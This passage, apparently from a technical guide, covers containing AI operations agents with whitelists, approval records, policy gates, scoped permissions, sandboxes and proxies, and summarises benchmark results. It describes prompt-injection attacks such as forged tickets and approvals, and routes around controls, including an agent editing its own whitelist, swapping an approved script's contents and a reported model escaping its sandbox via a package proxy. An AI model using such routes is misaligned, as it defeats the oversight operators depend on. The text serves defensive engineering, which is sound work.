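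The second program may also run much later. Suppose the team adds a fourth entry to the example whitelist, letting the agent edit the configuration of "web", the service it is supposed to repair. If the configuration names a program for the server to run whenever it starts, the agent could name one that restarts "db" and then trigger it by restarting "web". Both calls are on the whitelist, and neither restarts "db" by itself.

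A team therefore has to check the entries together. In Li's notation, the list is safe only if

Eff(c, σ) contains no prohibited effect, for every c in W and every σ that calls in W can bring about.

An engineer can work through this by hand when the whitelist has three entries and only one of them changes anything. Each new entry that writes something adds states to consider. For each such entry, it helps to check whether any program on the list, or any service it can restart, will run the written file as code or read it as configuration.

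A check that looks at each command separately can't catch an attack in which one command fetches a file, another makes it executable and a third runs it. *CARE* explicitly leaves out such attacks. ShellPlan partly prevents them by refusing to start any program stored in the agent's working folder. This protection doesn't extend to tools that normally run a project's own code, such as build and test tools. A team can still permit these tools, but Li's proof about which files and programs a command can touch doesn't cover them.

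### The agent can change the list

If the agent's account can write to the whitelist file, the agent can add an entry for "db" and then make a call that matches it, and the forbidden restart goes through even though the harness is working correctly. The same applies to anything else that determines which operations get through, including the code of the check, the command templates behind typed actions and the settings that select which list to load.

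An agent can gain the ability to edit its own whitelist by accident, because it is convenient to keep the whitelist in the same repository as the work. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that developers can put Claude Code's permission settings under version control, share them across an organisation and customise them individually. Version control is good practice for a whitelist, since it records who changed an entry and lets a colleague review the change. But if an operations agent can also commit to that repository, and the harness loads the latest version automatically, the agent can grant itself permissions. The harness should load a reviewed copy from somewhere the agent's account cannot write to.

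In Jing's design, the agent cannot write to the gate, its policy file or its records. A cryptographic fingerprint of the gate and the policy, also stored out of the agent's reach, would reveal any change to them. A team has to test this boundary, as a mishap during the experiments showed. In a run with the sandbox switched off, two attack commands deleted a supposedly protected file from the live installation, which the agent's account could still reach through an administrative network share. An automatic check detected the loss, and Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from the repeated run.

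An agent that can't edit the policy might still damage it or make it unavailable. By the principle of fail-safe defaults, a harness that finds no valid whitelist should refuse every call. Jing's system was designed to do this, but it refused in only 28 of the 32 fault cases.

The agent can also change what an entry refers to without editing the list. Suppose the gate approves a repair script by its file name, and the agent can write to that file. The agent can submit a harmless script, wait for approval and replace the contents before the executor runs it. Jing's first implementation had this fault because it checked the description of the action but not the file. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file.

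The fix ties the approval to the exact bytes of the script. The gate records a fingerprint of the script when approving it. The executor computes the fingerprint again just before running the script, and refuses to run it if the two differ. This second check raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3% and stopped all seven substitutions. For a permanent whitelist entry, it is simpler to keep the script somewhere the agent can't write to.

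ShellPlan handles a similar problem in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Git reads settings from the repository it is working on, and some of those settings make it start other programs. An agent that can write to the repository could therefore change what a permitted, read-only Git command does. Before each such command, ShellPlan checks the repository's settings against a list of harmless ones and stops if it finds any others. Operations tools that read a settings file from the current folder need the same check, or a fixed settings file that the agent can't change.

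### A permitted command is harmful at that moment

Restarting "web" is on the example whitelist, and it is often the right repair. But suppose "web" runs as three copies and two are already down. The third is slow but still serving customers, and restarting it would take the website down. The call is the same as when a restart is safe, and the whitelist checks only the call, so it must give the same result in both cases, however the entry is worded.

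The team could remove the restart from the list, but the agent would then lose one of its most useful repairs. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair live test systems, recorded the commands they used. Most commands only read information. The family of commands used for restarts made up 29% to 40% of those that changed something for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A third agent, Stratus, mostly made changes by editing the system's configuration, and such edits would be harder to whitelist safely.

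An attacker can exploit this without getting any forbidden call past the harness. False telemetry of the kind AIOpsDoom plants could lead an agent to restart "web" during the busiest hour of the day. The consequences depend on which operations the team has whitelisted. Koutidis and colleagues point out that a mistaken repair in an industrial plant could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, making it a physical safety issue.

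Code outside the model can still check some of the context. Before restarting a copy of "web", the harness could require that at least two others are healthy and that no deployment is in progress. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and impose a waiting period before a rule can act on the same target again. Limits like these keep an agent from repeating a mistake but don't prevent the first one.

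A condition can also fail if an attacker can influence the information it checks. A rule that permits a restart only when "web" is returning errors would stop an agent that acts on a false ticket, but not an attacker who can cause real errors by sending faulty requests. The number of healthy copies and the state of a deployment are harder for an outsider to influence, so they make better conditions. Every added condition can also block a restart that the team needs, for instance when the monitoring system has failed together with the service.

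Some relevant facts are not in any system the harness can query. The sales team may be giving a demonstration to a customer, or an engineer may be halfway through a manual repair and have told only her colleagues. If an untimely restart would do serious harm, the team should take the restart command off the whitelist and leave the decision to a person who can find out these facts.

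## How can a real exception be granted without letting text grant it?

A fixed whitelist blocks a forbidden command even when it is the right repair, as when "db" has hung. This is acceptable if an engineer has to step in only twice a year. But network teams routinely make approved configuration changes, and an agent that can never make one is of limited use. They may be tempted to add the command to the whitelist permanently, so that any later ticket can trigger it, or to let a model judge when an exception applies, so that the ticket's text can again influence what the agent runs.

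The harness can instead permit an extra operation for a limited time on the basis of an *approval record*. This is an entry in a change-management system, the software in which an organisation authorises and logs changes. It states what change someone has authorised, where and when, and the agent cannot write it. Let A_t be the set of operations with a valid approval record at step t. In the earlier notation, where W is the whitelist, C_t(x) the model's proposals and x the text it has read, the harness executes

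E_t(x) = C_t(x) ∩ (W ∪ A_t).

The containment argument still holds as long as A_t does not depend on x. A ticket claiming that the manager has approved a restart adds nothing to A_t, even if the claim is true. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) notes that such text "may describe an approval, but it does not create an approval". The claim can still lead the agent to look for a matching record, and to request one if there is none. The record resembles Hardy's capability, which also put authority into something the requester cannot forge.

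### A benchmark with genuine and forged approvals

Shayoni and colleagues tested this rule on network operations. In each scenario, an agent receives an operator's task, such as investigating packet loss, and one piece of operational text, such as a ticket note, firewall log or chat message. It then proposes a single tool call. Of the six simulated tools, three read telemetry, logs or runbooks, one opens an incident ticket, one reveals the network's internal layout, and one changes a configuration.

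Of the 130 scenarios, 40 contain only harmless text. Another 40 contain open instructions to ignore policy or skip approval, and 40 more mostly contain forged authority, such as an invented approval, emergency, runbook update or vendor notice. The last ten contain a genuinely approved configuration change that the agent should make. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempted the scenarios, giving 240 attack runs and 30 runs with a genuine approval.

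The researchers compared seven settings. One has no defence. Three change only the prompt: one adds rules about untrusted text and approvals, one repeats a reminder after the text, and one puts markers around the text. In another, a second call to the same model judges the proposal without seeing the ticket or the approval record. The last two use ordinary code. One always blocks the configuration tool, and the other, called the *policy gate*, reads the approval record.

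The gate permits a configuration change only if

- the record's status is "approved"
- its maintenance window is currently open
- it names the same tool, the same device and the same change
- it has a change request number.

If any of these conditions fails, the harness runs a safe call instead, such as fetching logs.

| Setting | Unsafe actions: open demands | Unsafe actions: mostly forged authority | Unsafe actions: all attacks | Approved changes made |
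| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Rules in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 100% |
| Rules and a reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

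In every setting that relied on a model's judgement, forged authority worked better than open demands. This fits the earlier argument that a forged approval doesn't have to contradict the prompt. However, the public hacking competition found no difference between forged authority and open demands.

The results also depended heavily on the model. With markers around the text, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1% of attack runs, Mistral in 5% and Qwen 2.5 in 49%. Even with the second model call, Qwen's rate was 29%. Larger models would probably do better, but a team can't assume a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

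With rules in the prompt, the models made all 30 approved changes, but that doesn't show they could recognise a real approval. Only the gate had access to the approval record, so the models apparently relied on the wording of the task and the ticket. The same models acted unsafely in more than a third of the runs with forged authority. The second model call has the same weakness, because it has no access to the record either. A strict judge would probably block genuine changes too, though this is untested.

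The "static allowlist" in Shayoni and colleagues' paper is actually a denylist with one entry, since it blocks the configuration tool and permits the other five. In 12 runs (5%), planted text still got the agent to reveal the network's layout through a tool that wasn't blocked. A whitelist of the four remaining tools would have prevented these leaks too. It would still have blocked all 30 approved changes, so the overblocking finding also applies to a real whitelist.

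### What the zero depends on

The policy gate's zero follows largely from the design of the benchmark. A configuration change counts as safe only if the approval record verifies it, and the gate permits a change only under the same condition. None of the attack scenarios came with a matching record, so only a bug could have let an unapproved change through, whichever model proposed it. (Shayoni and colleagues spell out the gate's rule only for configuration changes, so it is less clear how it recognised the 12 unsafe requests for the network's layout.)

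The paper states that its result assumes intact records. It also reports a 95% upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions, calculated from 0 out of 240. This bound does not measure how often the gate would fail in a company, because failures there would come mainly from wrong records or from routes around the gate, and the benchmark contains neither.

In a separate test without a model, the researchers gave the gate ten valid requests and 90 with errors, such as a wrong device, an expired window or a missing request number. It allowed the ten and blocked the 90. This shows that the code works as intended.

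The benchmark gives more evidence on whether the agent remains useful. With the gate, the executed action was useful in 99.2% of attack runs, because the fallback call usually helped with the diagnosis, and in 98.3% of runs on harmless scenarios. Without a defence, it was useful in 16.7% of attack runs.

A gate that compares names exactly can also block legitimate changes. Without a defence, 77% of the models' outputs needed repair before scoring, often because a model had used a non-standard name for an argument or device. The test software repaired outputs before passing them to the gate. In a real deployment, the code that translates a device's nickname into its official name becomes part of the defence, because a wrong translation could apply one device's approval to another. Typed actions with a fixed list of service names avoid most of this problem.

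The gate cannot detect when the records it relies on are wrong. An attacker might gain write access to the change-management system, an employee might enter the wrong device, or a record might stay open after the team has cancelled the work. If the ticket system is linked to the change-management system so that filling in a ticket field automatically sets a change to "approved", the ticket's author can still create an approval.

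An attacker could also exploit a valid record. The gate's published checks don't cover whether the agent has already used the approval. While the maintenance window is open, planted text could lead the agent to make an approved change too early or more than once. Applying the same configuration twice may be harmless, but a second restart of "db" would cause another interruption. The benchmark has only one tool call per scenario, so it doesn't test this.

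### Policy, system state and evidence

An approval record shows that someone authorised an operation, but the operation may not be safe by the time the agent proposes it. Bilal and colleagues propose a gate that also checks the system and the evidence. For an action a, system state σ and collected evidence D, the gate allows a if and only if

Π(a) = 1 and I(σ ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(D) = 1.

Π is the policy, which in the example would permit whatever is in W or A_t. σ ⊕ a is the state of the system after the action, and I tests whether that state satisfies the *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold. The last term checks where the evidence came from and whether it is consistent.

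Network engineers already have tools for checking the invariants. Batfish builds a model of the network from a proposed configuration, so engineers can check it before deployment. VeriFlow sits between the network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules. For a restart of "db", a team would probably have to write simpler conditions, such as that no backup is running. The team also has to consider what happens during the restart, which always makes the database unavailable for a while. Bilal and colleagues point out that a change can cause harm while it is under way, even if the final state is correct.

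They suggest checking the evidence by comparing metrics, traces and logs, and requiring more confirmation if these disagree by more than a set threshold. They warn that several sources can agree and still be wrong. The false diagnoses that AIOpsDoom plants may well pass such a check, because the errors are real and only their explanation is false.

An action has to pass all three tests, so strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval, and an approval can't override a failed invariant. If the manager approves a restart at 14:10 and a backup starts at 14:12, the harness should refuse the restart at 14:15.

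The gate is part of a *propose-commit split*, in which the model may propose a change but separate code decides whether to commit it. The model can therefore have a tool that files change requests, even for operations it may not execute. Reviewers and automatic checks can examine each proposal before it runs, and the executor runs exactly what they examined. Jing's fingerprint, which ties an approval to the exact bytes of a script, is one way to guarantee this. The state may change after approval, so the harness has to check the state again just before execution.

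Bilal and colleagues present these formulas as templates and do not claim that anyone has tested the full design. They also caution that even a correct gate guarantees only the properties it models, so it does not protect against outdated evidence, a bug in the checker or a restart command that fails halfway.

### Policies that fit the task

Rules that fit the current task can restrict an agent more tightly than one whitelist for all incidents. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) derives such rules from the user's request. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model writes a plan from the request and the tool catalogue. The plan lists the tools the task needs, restricts arguments whose values the request determines, and sometimes sets an order for the calls. Ordinary code then checks every call against the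 plan.

In one example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of an event's attendees. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to send an email, but the code blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

Shavit tested the method on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. The results cover 76 tasks and assume that stopping the harmful call would have stopped the attack. A *blocked* call is one that has no place in the plan, and a *flagged* call is one that is either blocked or held for review.

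| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

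The list of tools provided most of the protection, and enforcing the order blocked many tasks for the protection it added. Exempting lookups of the user's own data nearly halved the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks succeed. The exemption works because the harm usually comes from a later call that writes or sends something. Fetching a web page doesn't qualify, because the address itself can carry data out. When Shavit also exempted web fetches in the strictest version, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

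The audit adds little delay. Writing a plan takes a median of 3.6 seconds per task, and checking a call takes about six millionths of a second. The main drawback is that plans can leave out tools that legitimate tasks need, which happened in at least 15% of the harmless tasks. The share could be higher in operations, where the plan has the same difficulty as T_q, the minimal set of actions for a task.

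To recover some of these calls, Shavit adds a reasoning model that reviews flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the results of those calls, which might contain planted text. In the version that blocked the fewest tasks, it released 7 of 28 flagged harmless calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per decision. An attacker could still try to influence it through a call's arguments, and Shavit didn't test attacks aimed at it. A model like this may correct omissions in a plan, but it should not be able to release calls outside W ∪ A_t.

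The plan shouldn't be able to enlarge that set either. Shavit treats the user's request as trusted, so if a tired engineer asks to restart "db", the plan will probably include it. The harness should therefore execute a call only if it is in both the plan and W ∪ A_t.

The evidence for the audit comes from an old agent based on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2, the planted instructions failed in all 20 runs without any defence, so the audit had no successful attacks to prevent. A simpler defence has a model select the relevant tools before the agent starts. On the same recorded tasks, it reduced attack success to 6.5% without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed.

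Progent, another system for restricting tool calls, lets developers program rules about what an agent may do. According to Shavit, a model can also draft these rules from the user's request. The table's row for tools and arguments approximates this kind of policy but didn't test Progent itself, so the 4.3% doesn't establish how well Progent works or what drawbacks it has. As with any exception, the safety of drafted rules depends on what text can influence them. A ticket can't influence rules drafted from the request alone, but a model that revised the rules after reading the ticket could add "db" to them.

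The framework from Ji and colleagues uses *mandatory access control*, an operating-system approach in which administrators set rules, typically based on labels, that ordinary users and programs cannot waive. This suits restrictions that must hold no matter who makes the request. To grant an exception, someone has to change a label or a rule, so the right to change them needs the same protection as the approval records.

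### Tracking where the data came from

Kim and colleagues' defence, Prompt Flow Integrity, restricts what an agent can do with untrusted text. It divides the work between two agents. The trusted agent plans the task and holds the full credentials, but it sees only a numbered placeholder in place of untrusted text. It can pass the placeholder to a tool, or ask the untrusted agent, which has very limited rights, to extract something from the text. The answer comes back as another placeholder.

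Code outside both agents raises an alert if the trusted agent uses a placeholder in a privileged call or asks to read the text itself in order to follow it. The user sees the text, its source and the intended use, and decides whether to proceed. In the example, the trusted agent might ask which service is named in the ticket's restart request and pass the resulting placeholder to the restart tool. The engineer would then see that the name "db" came from the ticket, not from the database's own status.

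Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on AgentDojo and on tasks that require a Linux shell. With an ordinary agent, attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of the AgentDojo tasks and 95% to 100% of the shell tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, none succeeded. However, they counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, so this result holds only if users refuse every harmful request.

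The protection also made the system slower and less successful at its tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 62% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 81% for the ordinary agent, and 68% of the shell tasks, compared with 89%. In about three quarters of the cases where only the ordinary agent succeeded, the trusted agent had misused a placeholder or sent the other agent the wrong request. Tasks took 63% longer on AgentDojo and about three times as long in the shell.

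An operations agent would probably trigger many alerts, because its next action usually depends on logs and tickets that outsiders can influence. To reduce them, users can choose to always trust a source, and the system then applies that choice to later data of the same kind. If the engineer does this for the ticket queue after one genuine request, the next forged ticket won't raise an alert.

### What a human approver has to see

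The containment argument holds only if A_t doesn't depend on the text, but the people who create approval records also read tickets and agents' reports. If a false diagnosis persuades the manager, she will create a valid record and the gate will accept it, so containment depends as much on the quality of her review as on the code.

Bilal and colleagues suggest giving the approver a structured bundle instead of a chat transcript. For the restart of "db", it might look like this:

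| Part of the bundle | For the restart of "db" |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed change | One restart of "db" |
| Preconditions | "db" is still not responding, and no backup is running |
| Completed checks | Which services depend on "db", and whether its standby copy is up to date |
| Staged rollout | Not available for a single database |
| Rollback | A restart can't be undone, so the plan names the person who will switch to the standby copy if "db" doesn't come back |
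| Evidence | Links to the status and logs of "db", kept apart from anything that only the ticket claims |

The lack of a staged rollout and a real rollback is a good reason to treat "db" differently from "web". Bilal and colleagues similarly consider it generally low-risk to move traffic away from a failed front end that stores no data, while recovery operations on stored data can affect its order or permanence.

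The approver also needs time to read the bundle, so requests have to be rare. In the AgentDojo tests, an agent that asked before every tool call made 4.1 requests per task, and Prompt Flow Integrity made 1.5. At 50 tasks a day, the approver would get about 205 requests from the first and 75 from the second. If one of the 50 tasks contained an attack, the approver would have to spot it among dozens of harmless requests.

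Bilal and colleagues warn that approval can fail through fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust or unclear ownership, and that repeated requests with little information encourage people to approve out of habit. They found no long-term study of operators working with such agents, so nobody knows how quickly operators' attention declines. A whitelist helps because it settles routine cases without a human decision.

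A team might also save time by approving several steps at once. This is safe only if the record lists each operation. An approval for "whatever is needed to restore db" would expand A_t to everything the agent's account can do.

The approver should approve the exception in the change-management system, logged in with her own account. A message in the agent's chat isn't enough, because a model can't verify who typed it. The agent must not have a tool that can approve requests, or it could approve its own. The organisation also has to decide in advance who may approve changes to which service, because an incident can involve several teams. Otherwise, the manager responsible for "web" might approve a restart of another team's database.

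### A time-limited approval for "db"

Suppose "db" really has hung, and the ticket contains a claim that the manager has approved a restart. The team has given the agent one extra tool, which can file change requests but cannot approve them.

1. The agent proposes the restart. The harness finds no approval record and refuses.
2. The agent files a change request with the bundle. It mentions the ticket's claim and notes that no matching record exists.
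3. The engineer confirms from the status and logs that "db" has hung, and phones the manager. The manager has never heard of the ticket but agrees that a restart is necessary.
4. The manager logs in to the change-management system and approves one restart.
5. The agent proposes the restart again. The harness fetches the record directly from the change-management system, ignoring any copy that the model supplies, and checks it together with the current state of "db".
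6. The harness marks the approval as used, restarts "db" and logs the result.

The claim in the ticket was false, but this didn't matter because neither the refusal nor the restart depended on it. The approval record itself might contain the following:

| Field | Value | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation and target | Restart, "db" | The agent could stop "db" or restart something else |
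| Period of validity | 14:10 to 14:25 | A forged ticket next month could make use of an old approval |
| Number of uses | 1 | Planted text could cause a second restart before 14:25 |
| Conditions | "db" is not responding, and no backup is running | The harness could restart a database that had recovered in the meantime |
| Approver | The manager's account | Someone without authority over "db" could approve the restart |
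| Change request number | Link to the bundle | Nobody could later reconstruct what the manager had reviewed |

The harness marks the approval as used before it sends the command because a restart that times out may still have happened. If "db" doesn't come back up, the agent needs a new approval to try again. The 15-minute limit on the approval is a compromise, since a longer one gives an attacker more time to misuse the approval through planted text, while a shorter one may expire before the harness finishes its checks.

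Sometimes the manager is unreachable, or the change-management system is also down, perhaps because it stores its data in "db". The harness then can't find a valid record and should refuse, however urgent the ticket sounds. The engineer can still restart "db" from her own account if the team's emergency procedure permits it. Bilal and colleagues recommend logging such emergency bypasses separately from ordinary approvals, rejections and overrides, which lets the team see how often they happen. If engineers keep restarting "db" under the same conditions, the team can consider adding the restart to the whitelist with those conditions enforced in code. It should decide after the incident, when nobody is waiting for the database.

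## What do system permissions add beneath the whitelist?

Suppose an engineer edits the example whitelist and accidentally removes the limit on the restart entry, so that it accepts any service name. A forged ticket then leads the agent to propose restarting "db", and the harness runs the command. The database now restarts only if the account that sent the command has permission to restart it, and in the example so far, that account does.

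Let P be the set of operations that the agent can get any system to carry out, using its account and anything else within its reach. While the check works,

E_t(x) ⊆ (W ∪ A_t) ∩ P,

where W is the whitelist and A_t the set of operations with a valid approval record. If the check has a fault or the agent finds a route around it, all that remains is

E_t(x) ⊆ P.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term *blast radius* for what one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation decision is required. It depends on credentials, file permissions, network routes and any services that will act on the agent's behalf. A warning in the prompt does not reduce it. If the agent's account can't restart "db" but can ask a backup service to do so, the restart is still in P.

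### An account that cannot restart "db"

The simplest way to remove the restart from P is to give the agent its own account, which can read the status and logs of both services but restart only "web". On a single Linux server, an administrator can write a sudo rule that permits only one restart command. Cloud platforms use *roles*, which are named sets of permissions that administrators attach to accounts. With such an account, the faulty whitelist entry does no damage, because the server rejects the command.

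In Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, each agent's role applies to one *namespace*, a named part of the cluster, and is read-only by default. The role also leaves out four permissions that lead directly to wider rights: running commands inside a container, reading stored secrets, issuing tokens for other accounts, and changing roles.

Roles are coarse, however. A Kubernetes role can let an agent change how many copies of a service run, but it can't stop the agent from setting that number to zero, which would take the service down. Narasimha therefore adds *admission policies*, rules that the cluster's control interface applies to the content of each request. These rules apply even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. But Narasimha's example policy covers only the agents' own accounts, so it would not stop an agent that had stolen an engineer's token.

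Roles are also static. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that teams declare them at deployment, while an agent's needs depend on its current task. An account without the right to restart "db" can't do so even if the manager approves it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) handles this with two accounts. The agent's account can observe the system and file proposals. Only the broker's account can change protected resources, and it uses short-lived credentials after verifying a certificate for the change. In the example, the harness would pass the approved restart of "db" to the broker.

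This design depends on the platform rejecting changes from everyone else. On Amazon's cloud, for example, organisation-wide rules can deny high-risk changes unless the broker makes them. The broker's powerful permissions make it a target, so it should be a small program that contains no model and reads no tickets.

### Whose rights should the agent use?

When several people share an agent with powerful rights, it can become a confused deputy, using its rights for people who lack them. For example, a trainee with no access to "web" could ask the agent to restart it.

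*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes permission checks for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. An agent inherits the role of the person it works for and never exceeds it. If the tool has to run under a shared service account, the gateway attaches the account's credential only after checking that this person may act through that account. Without this check, everyone who can reach the tool would have the service account's full rights.

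Giving the agent the on-call engineer's rights doesn't solve the problem of the forged ticket, because she can restart "db" from her own account and so the agent could too. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent with a person's credential gets her access but doesn't use it as she normally would. She opens a record and decides what to copy elsewhere, whereas an agent can read every record it has access to, and instructions hidden in any of them can affect its next call.

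The agent should therefore have only the rights that its own account and the person's account have in common:

P = P_agent ∩ P_person.

With this rule, the trainee can't get the agent to restart "web", and the engineer can't get it to restart "db". When an alert starts the agent at night, it has no user's permissions to inherit. The gateway then uses the agent's service account and refuses any operation that requires a user's identity. For many operations agents, P_agent is the only limit, so the team should keep it narrow.

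Read access has a similar problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a chat channel and may disclose salaries that most members aren't entitled to see. To prevent this, the agent would have to use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but OAuth, which is usually used to let software act on a person's behalf, has no standard way to work these out. An operations agent that posts log lines in an incident channel could disclose customers' data in the same way.

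### Credentials, sandboxes and network limits

By July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had spent six months assessing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the failures that recurred in the agents it could exploit:

- People could use the agent without needing specific permission to do so.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
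- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, in plain text.

NVIDIA doesn't report failure rates or how many agents it tested, so the list doesn't show how common these failures are. Most of the agents were connected to a chat service, and some were coding tools or personal assistants. But the failures don't depend on the agent's purpose, so an operations agent could have all four.

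Several agents held the credentials of individual users but were accessible to any authorised user of the internal network. The red team could misuse those credentials through the agent and could often extract them. An attacker can then use the extracted credentials from another machine, where the agent's whitelist doesn't apply.

NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping **secrets** out of both the model's input and the environment in which its commands run. A separate secrets manager should store them and release each one only to the process that needs it. Teams often put secrets in environment variables, but an agent that can run commands in the same environment can print them. If a task requires a credential, the team should give the agent a short-lived token with narrow rights and revoke it when the task ends. *SUDP* (2026) aims to let an agent trigger an authorised operation without ever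 holding a reusable credential. In the example, the program that restarts "web" would hold the key, and the agent would receive only the result.

A **sandbox** is a restricted environment that limits which files and programs a process can use. NVIDIA considers whitelists of shell commands a limited defence, partly because they usually include test runners and package installers, which, like interpreters, can run an attacker's code. If an agent needs a shell, NVIDIA still recommends a strict whitelist, but inside an isolated environment. The operating system should also let the agent write only to a workspace from which no files can be run. Otherwise, even an agent without a shell could write to a start-up file that another program later runs.

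*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sandbox may block legitimate work and can't prevent prompt injection by itself. A sandbox is also less useful for an operations agent than for a coding agent, because the operations agent's job is to change systems outside the sandbox. If the agent can send a valid restart command to the server, isolating the agent's own machine won't protect "db".

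Network limits should block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of destinations. Where such limits were in place, the red team had to carry out each step through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The team could still get secrets out by persuading agents to reveal them in chat replies.

Each permitted destination also has its own connections, which an agent may be able to use. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its sandbox through a package proxy that its network whitelist allowed. GitLab advises limiting what such a proxy can contact and blocking the administrative functions that its ordinary clients never use. An operations team should check its monitoring server in the same way, since a server that the agent is only allowed to query might be able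 to restart services.

In the example, each of these layers could stop a restart of "db" after another defence had failed:

| What has failed | Layer that still holds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whitelist accepts any service name | The agent's account has no right to restart "db" | The server refuses |
| The agent runs a command without going through the check | The sandbox contains no credentials for the server | The server refuses |
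| The agent finds an administrator's old token | Tokens are short-lived | The token has expired |
| The agent finds a valid administrator's token | Network limits | The agent can't reach the interface that restarts "db" |

The last row requires the agent to have no network route to that interface. If "web" and "db" share an interface, as they would in a Kubernetes cluster, the agent has to send its legitimate requests through a separate tool server.

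### Policy on both sides of a tool call

An account's permissions determine which tickets the agent can open, but usually not which parts of a ticket the model should read. Millstone and colleagues put a proxy between the agent and the systems it uses, and have it check both the call and the response. A call passes through these steps:

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling. The agent can't choose or change this identity.
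2. The proxy translates the call into a typed operation on a specific resource.
3. It permits the call, refuses it, or holds it for an outside decision.
4. It narrows a permitted request if necessary, for example to the tickets of one project.
5. It sends the request with a credential that the agent never sees.
6. It removes forbidden records and fields from the response, and masks sensitive values, before the model reads it.

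Two policies control these steps. The data owner sets the limit on what any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow that limit. In the example, the database team could forbid restarts of "db" in its owner policy, and an engineer could not restore that right by configuring the agent carelessly. Neither policy can allow more than the credential permits.

Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which handle tickets and IT requests. They ran 3,621 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt and worked with or without the proxy. A *trace failure* means that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through.

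| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With every group of related scenarios weighted equally, the proxy reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Adding rules to the prompt cut exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%, but forbidden changes only from 8.1% to 5.5%. Using a second model to review the agent's answers did little better, with trace failures in 58.6% of trials on Claude Sonnet. The review took place after the agent had already read the data and made the changes.

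Part of the drop in fulfilled tasks was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks called for something that the policy refused or held. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the proxy altered a request or response. Only five tasks passed through unaltered, too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

Some information still leaked. In four trials, an agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matching rows. The evaluation is also limited as evidence about operations, because it mainly concerns data and forbidden changes were fairly rare even without the proxy. The released version can hold a call for approval but can't resume it afterwards, so the trials don't test approvals. The researchers work for Redpanda Data,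 which runs a fuller version of the system in production, but all the results come from simulated systems.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

A harness can also leave risky tools out of the list the model sees until they are needed. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give each tool a risk level ρ and a set α of facts that must be established before the tool appears. For sending an email, α might contain a confirmed recipient. At each step, code works out a route from the current state s to the goal, preferring routes with fewer risky tools. F is the set of tools that could come next on that route, and the model sees

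V = {tool in F : ρ is low, or α ⊆ s}.

An agent asked only to summarise an email isn't shown the tool for sending one, so an instruction in the email can't make the agent use it. This assumes that the harness also refuses calls to hidden tools, because, as Millstone and colleagues stress, hiding a tool is not enough if the agent can still call it.

To test the worst case, Iyer and Babu used a simulated agent that follows every planted instruction whose tool it can see. They made 240 attacks on it for each method of choosing tools:

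| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next ones on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next ones, with risk and authorisation checked | 0.18 | 0% |

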